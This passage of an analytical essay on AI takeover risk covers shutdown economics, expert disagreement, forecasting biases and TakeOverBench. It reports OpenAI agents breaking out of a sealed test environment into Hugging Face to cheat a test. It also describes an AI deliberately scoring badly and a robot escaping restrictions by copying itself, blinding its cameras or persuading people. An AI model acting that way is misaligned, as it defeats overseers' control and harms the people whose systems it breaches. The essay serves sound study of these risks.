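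Shutting down the big AI data centres would be a more sensible measure, particularly if governments had prepared for it. There are few of them, they use enormous amounts of electricity, and their owners know how to turn them off. But some of them also run services other than AI. When part of Amazon's cloud service in Virginia failed for most of a day in October 2025, it took down more than a thousand websites and apps, including those of banks.

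The closure would also leave smaller sites running. Suppose an AI had 100,000 copies at work and a shutdown stopped 99% of them. The remaining 1,000 could still write emails and threaten people, but they would do research and build up their forces a hundred times more slowly. This might give defenders several months to find them. A shutdown would work best against an AI that still needed very large computers, and much less well once a good copy could run in somebody's basement.

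### Getting rivals to agree

A government would have to order a shutdown before it was sure of the danger. If *L* is the harm it expects from the AI, *p* the chance that the alarm is genuine, *e* the share of the harm that a shutdown would prevent, and *C* the cost, it should act if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

With *L* = 100, *C* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, it should act if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the alarm is genuine. But if rival countries keep their data centres open and the AI keeps running there, *e* might be only 0.05, and the threshold rises to 20%. If the economy depends on AI and *C* is 20, the threshold is 40% when the rivals cooperate, and when they don't, it should not act even if it is certain the alarm is genuine.

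Each rival would have reason to hesitate, because the first country to shut down would lose money and perhaps part of its defences, and couldn't easily tell whether the others had really followed. The others might suspect the alarm was a trick to make them shut down. The AI could encourage that suspicion, perhaps by making the attack look like the work of a foreign government. Rivals can cooperate if they trust the evidence, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s when they backed a worldwide campaign against smallpox. But that campaign took more than a decade, and vaccinating people didn't weaken either country.

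RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played an American president's senior advisers and had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They especially needed to find out who was behind it, since other countries' responses would depend on that. Hugging Face and OpenAI took until 20 July to realise, by comparing stolen passwords and similar evidence, that they were investigating the same break-in from opposite ends. Two friendly companies could make that comparison in an afternoon, but the American and Chinese governments would probably find it much harder to show each other such evidence.

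So it helps to prepare as much as possible beforehand. Governments could agree on what evidence would justify a shutdown, practise closing a few data centres at a time, and make sure hospitals and power stations can run without AI. Each step lowers *C* or raises *e*, and none requires anyone to believe a takeover is likely.

### Warnings and second chances

Yudkowsky has long argued that people would get no second attempt against a superintelligence, because the first one able to win would win. The standard reply is that weaker AIs would try first and fail. Both could be right. Failed attempts might teach people a great deal about AIs that can't win, but less about the first AI that can, because it would have an ability the others lacked.

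People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Engineers found damage to the rubber seals of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets after several flights. Since every shuttle had come back safely, managers began treating the damage as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed on *Challenger*, killing its crew of seven. The essay *We have been warned* argues that the Hugging Face incident poses a similar danger, because OpenAI could probably patch over the problem for a time, and people would then take the warning less seriously.

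Ajeya Cotra said in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview (*Ajeya Cotra*) that the Hugging Face breach may be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". Companies and officials did respond. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down some of their training to make it safer (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). OpenAI also delayed its next model, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 30 September METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). But commercial pressure continued. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington pushing for the quick release of his latest model (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

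Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it cut nothing.

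This is good news about the models of July 2026, but it offers little reassurance about their successors. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, they will become less safe as those abilities grow. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers the danger that AIs will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

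An early warning does little for the rest of the world if the company that receives it can keep it private. In July KQED pointed out that no law requires AI companies to tell the public when a model gets out, although California makes companies report stolen data. Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did, and Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had gone public. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both kept quiet, Anthropic might still not have found the January case.

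## Why the danger is hard to demonstrate in advance

Every incident so far has involved AIs that people could stop. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and nobody could safely build a hostile one to test whether it would defeat us. Anyone trying to show in advance that it would has to argue indirectly, and each indirect argument has its own difficulty.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

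People who fear a takeover often compare a superintelligence to a strong chess program, which you can expect to beat a beginner even though you can't predict its moves. (If you could, you would be as good as it is.)

Chess players can even put a number on such a prediction. Their ratings come from past results, and a player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score this share of the available points:

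1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives about 99%. The formula uses ratings calculated from past results, without any information about openings or tactics.

Kaveh is right that the physical world has friction that a chessboard lacks, but that doesn't mean we can never predict a winner outside a game. The comparison would be fairer if we knew as much about struggles for power as we do about chess, starting with a record of who wins them.

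MIRI points to Go, where AIs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. But that record is weak evidence about other contests, and it doesn't perfectly predict results even in Go. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

AIs are also accumulating successes in skills that matter more for a takeover, such as persuading strangers and breaking into companies. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a reason to interpret these successes cautiously. AI's abilities are so uneven that an AI that beats experts in one contest may be far better than they are at some things and very bad at others. In the debating experiments, for instance, the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed.

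Past cases don't clearly show that greater intelligence brings power. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, but AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* notes that among animals in general, intelligence doesn't seem to go with dominance. Chimpanzees, for example, are much cleverer than rats but far less numerous. People also don't usually lose power by owning software that is much better than they are at something.

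Chess also has fixed rules, which let a program practise. AlphaGo Zero, one of the Go programs that MIRI cites, played itself 4.9 million times in three days. An AI planning a takeover could rehearse only in simulations, whose accuracy would be limited by what it knew about the ministers and soldiers involved. But the lack of fixed rules also means defenders can't list all the moves the AI could make.

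Finally, we would need to know how much skill can achieve. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, because extra skill doesn't help against someone who makes no mistakes. In chess extra skill helps a lot, and players can measure how much by giving the weaker side a head start. The best programs often beat grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight, but a grandmaster with a large enough head start would beat any of them. Against a superintelligent AI, humans would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the off switches, but nobody has found a way to measure how large a head start that is.

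The chess comparison rebuts one bad argument, that an AI couldn't take over because nobody can say how it would. But it gives no reason to put the AI's chance of success at 99% rather than 9%.

### The dilemma of detail

When sceptics ask how the AI would win, believers can answer vaguely or in detail, and neither works well. Saying only that a superintelligence would find a way sounds like an appeal to magic. A detailed story gives the sceptic something to attack at every step, and it is also less probable than the vague claim, because each added detail could turn out differently.

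Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, gives examples of both. The AI 2027 website describes an AI that secretly infects almost everyone with a disease, sends drones after the survivors and scans the brains of the dead. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg complains that he buried this estimate under dry qualifications. Protesters from the group Stop AI made themselves clearer, with posters announcing that AI will kill us all.

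Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but often makes it feel more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed this with an invented woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and deeply concerned about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. When another group chose which to bet on to win $10, 56% made the same mistake.

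Professional forecasters do much the same. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average chance of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Students likewise gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned more than a thousand people somewhere in North America, and a 3.1% chance to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

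Yudkowsky knew about these experiments. In *Conjunction Fallacy* he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. His own story about proteins and molecular machines also contains many details.

The forecasters' mistake is understandable, because each saw only one of the questions, and some of the first group may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. Someone who reads a good takeover scenario may also learn of a route she had overlooked, and can then reasonably think takeover more likely than before. But she would be wrong to judge that particular scenario more likely than takeover by any means.

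Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people tend to overrate outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, compared with outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. In a takeover story, the AI usually has the plan. A suspicious accountant or a badly timed power cut might save humanity, but the story leaves out such events because each is unlikely.

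### Naming the possibilities

A description can also change how likely an event seems without adding conditions to the event. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that an event seems more probable when somebody "unpacks" it by naming some of the ways it could happen. Naming a possibility may remind people of it or lead them to give it more weight.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this on doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

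In a second test, each of 52 doctors in Tel Aviv estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack, ranging from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

If researchers asked separate groups about takeover by persuasion, by blackmail, by hacked weapons and by robot factories, the estimates might well add up to more than another group's estimate for takeover by any means. The same would probably happen with ways of surviving. So anyone who reads a long list of ways an AI could win should also ask for a list of ways it could fail. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail. Asking about only two outcomes also helps. When medical students judged either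 the chance that the heart patient would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it, their average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

Later experiments found that unpacking a possibility into examples can make it seem less likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old who loved her stuffed animals hated some types of pet. Across all the questions, the average answer was 56.2 out of 100 with no examples, 57.3 with a good example, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 with a poor one, such as horses. The question that named horses still covered every type of pet. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) also found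 that untypical examples lowered estimates.

This may be why people who reject nanotechnology tend to feel they have also rejected takeover. A varied list of examples may have the opposite effect. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people for *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* and found that people gave higher estimates when the examples differed from one another than when they were similar. A writer might therefore make takeover seem more likely by listing a bribe, a hacked drone and a flattered president instead of three hacked drones, without showing that any of them would work. None of the experiments was about AI, and people may respond differently to real arguments about it.

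### The robot in the chalk circle

Scientists often build mathematical models when intuitions are misleading. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked in *Extinction Risks from AI* what a model would have to contain to help us judge the claim that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether the claim is true.

They explain their method with a dispute about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model with many errors can still help settle this, but a model in which the Moon stands still is useless, however accurate it is otherwise.

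The argument for extinction has four steps. People can't state exactly what they value, so the AI's goal will be slightly wrong. An AI with a wrong goal can usually get more of what it wants by taking its surroundings apart for resources. People need those surroundings to live. A powerful enough AI will get round any restrictions people place on it. Kovarik and colleagues derive a condition from each step, and each condition seems to make the model harder to analyse.

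The first condition is that the things people care about can't be basic items in the model. If the AI chooses between a button marked "help" and one marked "harm", the modeller has assumed the difficulty away. She has to build people out of simpler parts and work out which arrangements of those parts count as a happy person.

Second, the AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything, which makes the number of possible situations enormous. A model with only 300 objects, each either whole or in pieces, has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

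The third condition is that some outcomes must represent human extinction, so the model has to include what people need to survive. Many of the simple worlds researchers test AIs in have no such outcome. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, the worst an AI can do is crash the boat.

Finally, the model must give the AI at least one way round its restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wants power but can also answer hard questions, such as how to cure cancer. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might persuade somebody to carry out its instructions by promising to put him in charge of the Earth. It might build a second robot out of spare parts, which nobody has told to stay in the circle, or copy itself to a nearby computer. It might damage its cameras so that it can't see the line, or rub out the chalk. Or it might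 use a trick that its owners don't know is possible. For example, people who relied on walls for privacy did not expect anyone to see through them with WiFi signals.

Each of these escapes complicates the mathematics. If the robot can bargain with people, the modeller has to predict how they will respond and how the robot expects them to respond. If it can copy itself, the number of robots keeps changing. If it can rub out the chalk, the model has to include the circle as an object, whereas most models treat a restriction as an unbreakable rule. OpenAI's agents likewise treated the sealed environment of their hacking test as a barrier they could get past. And if the modeller wants to include tricks unknown to the robot's designers, he or she has to decide what those might be.

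Kovarik and colleagues add that the modeller must at least have tried to make the model accurate. A rigorous proof would also require excellent experts who can find the AI's best strategies and show that they are the best. Experts can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions.

Experiments are no easy substitute, because we shouldn't test the claim unless we are already confident that it is false, and even indirect tests usually require somebody to build a more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that present scientific methods might be unable to show whether AI could cause human extinction.

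They give reasons to expect that a good model would be very complicated, but they haven't proved that no manageable one exists. They also assume an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, and real AIs may never have that. A takeover that left people alive might be even harder to model than extinction, because everyone can agree on whether humans are extinct, but the modeller would have to define when they had lost control.

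They see some hope in splitting the problem into independent parts that researchers can study separately. But some of the parts are not independent. An AI that can hack is also better at blackmail, so separate studies of the two could each be reassuring even if the combination was dangerous.

### A claim that nobody can safely test

In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap complains that there is hardly any evidence for the extraordinary claim that AI will probably kill everyone. If believers explain that no test could provide such evidence, a sceptic can reply that an untestable claim deserves little belief.

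This is a good reply to people who say an AI is dangerous if it misbehaves and hiding something if it behaves well. Either could be true in a particular case, but someone who becomes more worried whatever the AI does is no longer learning from the evidence.

The reply is less convincing against the claim itself, because a claim that we can't test safely is different from one that no observation could refute. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they used what they knew about nuclear reactions to calculate that any such fire would die out, and they were right. But calculations based on good physics can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one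 form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The physicists could calculate because they had measured similar reactions in the laboratory. Nobody has comparable measurements for a struggle between people and a superintelligence. The claim that people would hold out is as hard to test as the claim that they would lose, which is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

It also means that people's conclusions depend heavily on what they believed beforehand. AI Impacts finds the argument for takeover suggestive but not watertight, and says its conclusion depends strongly on how readily one believes that anything could destroy the world. Suppose two people agree that the evidence so far is ten times as likely in a world where a hostile superintelligence would beat us as in one where it wouldn't. One started by giving the AI a 10% chance of winning, because stronger groups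 have often overpowered weaker ones, and the other started at 0.1%, because so many predictions of doom have failed. The same evidence should take the first to about 53% and the second to about 1%. They could agree about every experiment and incident and still be almost as far apart as Christiano and the sceptics.

Both sides could say in advance what would change their minds. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, suggests that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 comes and the situation feels much as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compares the way people talk about the threat to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising. The proposal doesn't define precisely what would count as a change, but AIs that break into other companies without orders probably would.

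Christiano's forecast is easier to score. Suppose you find his 50% estimate and a sceptic's 1% equally believable today. If November 2029 comes without a takeover, you should think the sceptic about twice as likely to be right as Christiano, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and Christiano gave it 50%. This would be evidence against Christiano's estimate, but it wouldn't refute it. He could also fairly point out that his estimate assumed development at full speed, and that companies had slowed down.

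### Evidence in too many fields

The evidence we do have is hard to put together, because it comes from psychology, computer security, military affairs and industry. A psychologist can judge a persuasion experiment, and Steckler can judge whether anyone could steal an attack helicopter by computer, but very few people can judge both. Most AI researchers have no special knowledge of either.

Experts can't simply judge one step each and combine their answers. Suppose a psychologist estimates how often an AI could talk an engineer into breaking a safety rule. She will probably picture a conversation between strangers, since that is what the experiments tested. A security specialist could tell her that the AI may already have read ten years of the engineer's email, and someone who runs power stations could tell her that the engineer can't do anything important without a second signature. Both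 facts matter a lot to her estimate, and she has no particular reason to know either.

Even people in the same organisation can fail to combine what they know. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools. In August the bureau's Minneapolis office became suspicious of a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, and had him arrested. Nobody connected the two cases before the attacks of 11 September. Both offices at least knew they were looking for terrorists, whereas a psychologist who studies persuasion and an engineer who studies robot hands may never have thought of their work as evidence about an AI takeover.

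### Keeping count of dangerous abilities

The website TakeOverBench tries to bring some of this evidence together. It is run by two campaign groups, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, the second of which wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful AIs. The groups began with nine dangerous capabilities that Toby Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, chose public tests to represent them, and linked the capabilities to four takeover scenarios.

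This partly avoids the dilemma of detail, because no particular story has to come true. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* admits that it can't predict exactly how a takeover would unfold, and claims only that scenarios like its own become possible once AIs have the necessary capabilities.

In April 2026 TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* listed these scores, among others:

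| Capability | Test | Best score | Months since last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of its own situation | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Spreading by itself | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Hacking | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Long-term planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 |

These percentages are easy to misread, because a 60% score for persuasion does not mean that an AI is 60% of the way to being able to win over a general. MakeMeSay tests whether one AI can trick another into saying a particular word. ForecastBench tests how well an AI predicts events, which is a different skill from influencing them. The site listed no test for deception, although deception is one of the nine capabilities and most routes to takeover depend on staying hidden. It also listed no test of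 whether AIs could run factories or robots.

When the organisers launched the site, they acknowledged that some of the scores were badly out of date. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* said that nobody had run RepliBench on newer models for almost a year, that academics had paid little serious attention to takeover scenarios, and that nobody knew exactly how capable an AI would have to be to be dangerous.

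The planning score shows how much depends on that last question. METR measures the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI can complete half the time. TakeOverBench at first counted eight hours as 100%. A commenter who spoke for METR objected that eight hours was not enough for a takeover and suggested at least 40, partly because people can't start a viable company with a plan that takes only a week. The commenter later called even 40 hours an initial guess at a warning threshold. TakeOverBench raised its 100% mark to 40 hours in January 2026. The 12% in the table for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore represents 4.8 hours, which would have scored 60% on the old scale.

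The scores also don't measure what an AI would choose to do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, if it obediently helps a criminal, and that a misaligned model need not be dangerous. An AI that never disobeys anyone could get the highest scores, and a hostile AI might do badly on purpose. The tests don't cover what equipment people have connected to the AI or how well its skills work in combination. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together, which no one could have predicted from the hacking score available in April.

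TakeOverBench also tracks only AI capabilities, not defences. The best scores can only rise as new models come out, so its charts will show takeover getting closer even if defenders are improving faster. It could also record how long companies take to notice that an AI has got loose and how long they then take to stop it, starting with OpenAI's eight weeks.

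## What happens when the scenarios are put to sceptics

Sceptics often doubt the premises of a takeover story, such as whether anyone will build a superintelligence or why it would be hostile. But the person telling the story usually assumes they doubt that the AI would win.

### Where experts part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026; first version December 2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI over eight years. Three AI models sorted each guest's remarks into conclusions and premises, filling in premises the guest had left unsaid. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to look for root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on another disagreement.

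| What the two sides disagreed about | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest of the disagreements were about definitions. The guests often discussed present facts but disagreed about them relatively little. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how machines that don't exist yet would behave, so neither can refute the other with a measurement. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks persuasive AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence safe permanently would mean writing the most complex software ever and never making a mistake, because there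 would be no second chance.

Two of the optimists' main arguments were that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and that an AI, because it is designed, would lack the drives that evolution gave us. Neither argument is about who would win a conflict between humans and a superintelligent AI, so a guest who holds these views could fully accept a story about a blackmailed minister and remain just as optimistic.

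These results depend heavily on the AI models that did the reading. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked only the extraction, not the harder task of deciding which disagreements were roots.

### Ten steps on Twitter

A series of Twitter polls in 2023 came closer to asking who would win. The writer who ran them thought the AI would obviously win and wanted to know where other people's doubts began. Respondents had to assume that a superintelligence was loose on the internet, could copy itself, and wanted everyone dead, but could not improve itself or invent anything truly new. The scenario had ten steps. The AI would make money, hire people, use them to get things done, stop any other superintelligence from existing, gather more power, and repeat as necessary. People would notice but fail to shut it down. Its helpers would then take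 control, and it would automate the infrastructure and kill everyone. Respondents judged each step assuming the earlier ones had worked.

The most disputed step was stopping other superintelligences, which 43.7% thought would probably work and 48.6% thought would not. The doubt about this step resembles Lee and Buterin's objection that people would have powerful AIs of their own. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% thought the AI would probably succeed and 49.1% thought it would not.

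Roughly 30% of respondents rejected each of the last five steps. If people had objected to each step independently, only about 17% (0.7⁵) would have accepted all five. The pollster concluded that mostly the same people objected each time, though he couldn't link one person's answers to different questions. About a third expected humans to survive even after a hostile AI had taken control and automated everything it needed. These people probably don't believe in the AI they were told to imagine, or picture a world with several of them, rather than having found a flaw in that particular step. More detail about infrastructure won't change their minds.

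The respondents were one writer's Twitter audience, so we can learn little about the public from the percentages. The pattern is more informative, and suggests that arguing over a scenario one step at a time is often a waste of effort, because sceptics' doubts are about what intelligence can do in general.

### Eight weeks of argument

A longer attempt to find the source of the disagreement ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, made forecasts and argued by video and in writing. The worried group were experts on AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

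At the start of the debate, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

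The two groups understood each other's arguments well enough to summarise them, and agreed that AI would probably outdo people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

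The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. To illustrate the effect of a good question, the institute describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. He might raise his estimate to about 3.4% if the dangerous result came in, or lower it to about 0.4% if it didn't. Either would be a large change for him, but even 3.4% is far below 20%.

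In these forecasts, a catastrophe counted only if humanity died out or collapsed for at least a million years. They are therefore not estimates of takeover as defined here, since an AI that ruled over a prosperous population would not have qualified. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried. Some sceptics disliked their label, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

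Opponents often fail to converge in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. Asked whether anyone had changed their mind, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

Neither side's record settles whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from 2022 that had come due by mid-2025, and superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups expected more impact from AI in the spring of 2026 than they had nine months earlier. That was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The sceptics of 2023 said theory didn't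 persuade them but real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would, so it would be well worth asking the same 22 people again.

### What an article or a talk can change

Members of the public change their minds more easily than forecasters, at least for an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had shifted than if they hadn't. They also had less faith in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions about it before and after, which may explain some of the change. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to takeover.

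The main part of the experiment tested wording by giving another 718 people neutral articles, some of which described AI as if it were a person that thinks and decides. The humanlike wording made little or no difference to their opinions, so critics who blame fear of AI on such language may be overestimating its influence, at least over a single sitting.

A live event in March 2026 had a similar result. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes and then answered objections for about 50. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

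Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts find the case unconvincing, and people who come to hear a book with that title are not typical. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers much the same question, the median answer was 5%. The audience also knew what the speaker hoped they would say. Nobody asked them again a month later, and much of the effect may have faded, as with the persuasion experiments.

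The public's greatest fears about AI are fairly ordinary. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of American attitudes, respondents worried most about faked photos and recordings that could manipulate an election, and almost 40% were "extremely concerned". They worried next most about AI phone calls and messages that trick people into giving away personal information, and less about robots that care for the sick or the elderly. Someone explaining how an AI could gain power might therefore do better to begin with deception than with robots.

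### Not having heard and not being convinced

Advocates often suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some support for this in a survey of 111 AI experts. The experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as a future agent they can't. Those who saw it as a tool knew less about safety research. About 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and avoid being switched off.

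Among experts who knew a fair amount about how people might supervise AIs more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. But knowledge explains less of the disagreement than this gap suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Scepticism may also lead to lack of knowledge, since people seldom read much about a subject they think is nonsense.

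Field also had each expert read one of four short texts, including a vivid story about the near future and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Neither of these two changed opinions much. With only 87 people split among the texts, the survey could easily have missed a small effect, but it found no sign of the mass conversion one would expect if these experts had merely lacked a good explanation.

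The two kinds of sceptic are fairly easy to tell apart in conversation. A sceptic who hasn't heard the argument can't state it, and often raises objections, such as that we could pull the plug, that have standard answers. One who has weighed it can state it in a form its supporters would accept and say which premise she rejects. The superforecasters could do this after 80 hours of work. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes going to conferences on the threat, liking the people there, and feeling as if he were at a service of someone else's faith. Another lecture is unlikely to convince him. He says he judges systems by what they can do and how people use them, so he would need evidence of that kind.

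The same distinction applies to believers. The newcomers at Harvard became more worried and much more confident after about an hour with an author who was promoting his book. They may be right, but they had not weighed the case against his argument. In Field's survey, the people most concerned about AI knew slightly less than the others about how machine learning works.

### The charge of science fiction

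IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that Vice President J. D. Vance dismissed the fear of an AI takeover after meeting technology leaders at the White House in September 2026. Skynet is the military computer in the *Terminator* films that starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. Vance said many Americans imagine AI taking over the nuclear weapons and having robots kill people, but "that's just not gonna happen."

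Vance may well be right about Skynet, and RAND's researchers agree about the nuclear weapons, at least for now. But the report of his remarks gives no argument, and the scenario he rejected leaves out persuasion, blackmail and the willing handover of power. He accepted that AI is remarkably good at helping hackers, and recommended better cyber defence and holding companies liable for their products. Both would also help against a rogue AI. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, regards the vice president's half-sceptical manner as an act and a model for Republicans after Trump. If it is an act, Vance's words are better evidence of what he thinks voters want to hear than of what he believes.

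The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that he doesn't find the argument that AI will turn on us plausible in the slightest. He thinks people who expect this are unconsciously describing Silicon Valley, where founders pursue growth at all costs and treat competition as war, and attributing the founders' values to the machine.

This could explain why the idea appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but they have other reasons to believe it, including a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company to cheat in a test. The agents had apparently learned to put scores above rules, which is fairly close to the attitude Chiang describes, and firms that compete ruthlessly may well train AIs that do the same. Chiang's objection, like Franzen's, is about whether an AI would be hostile, not about who would win.

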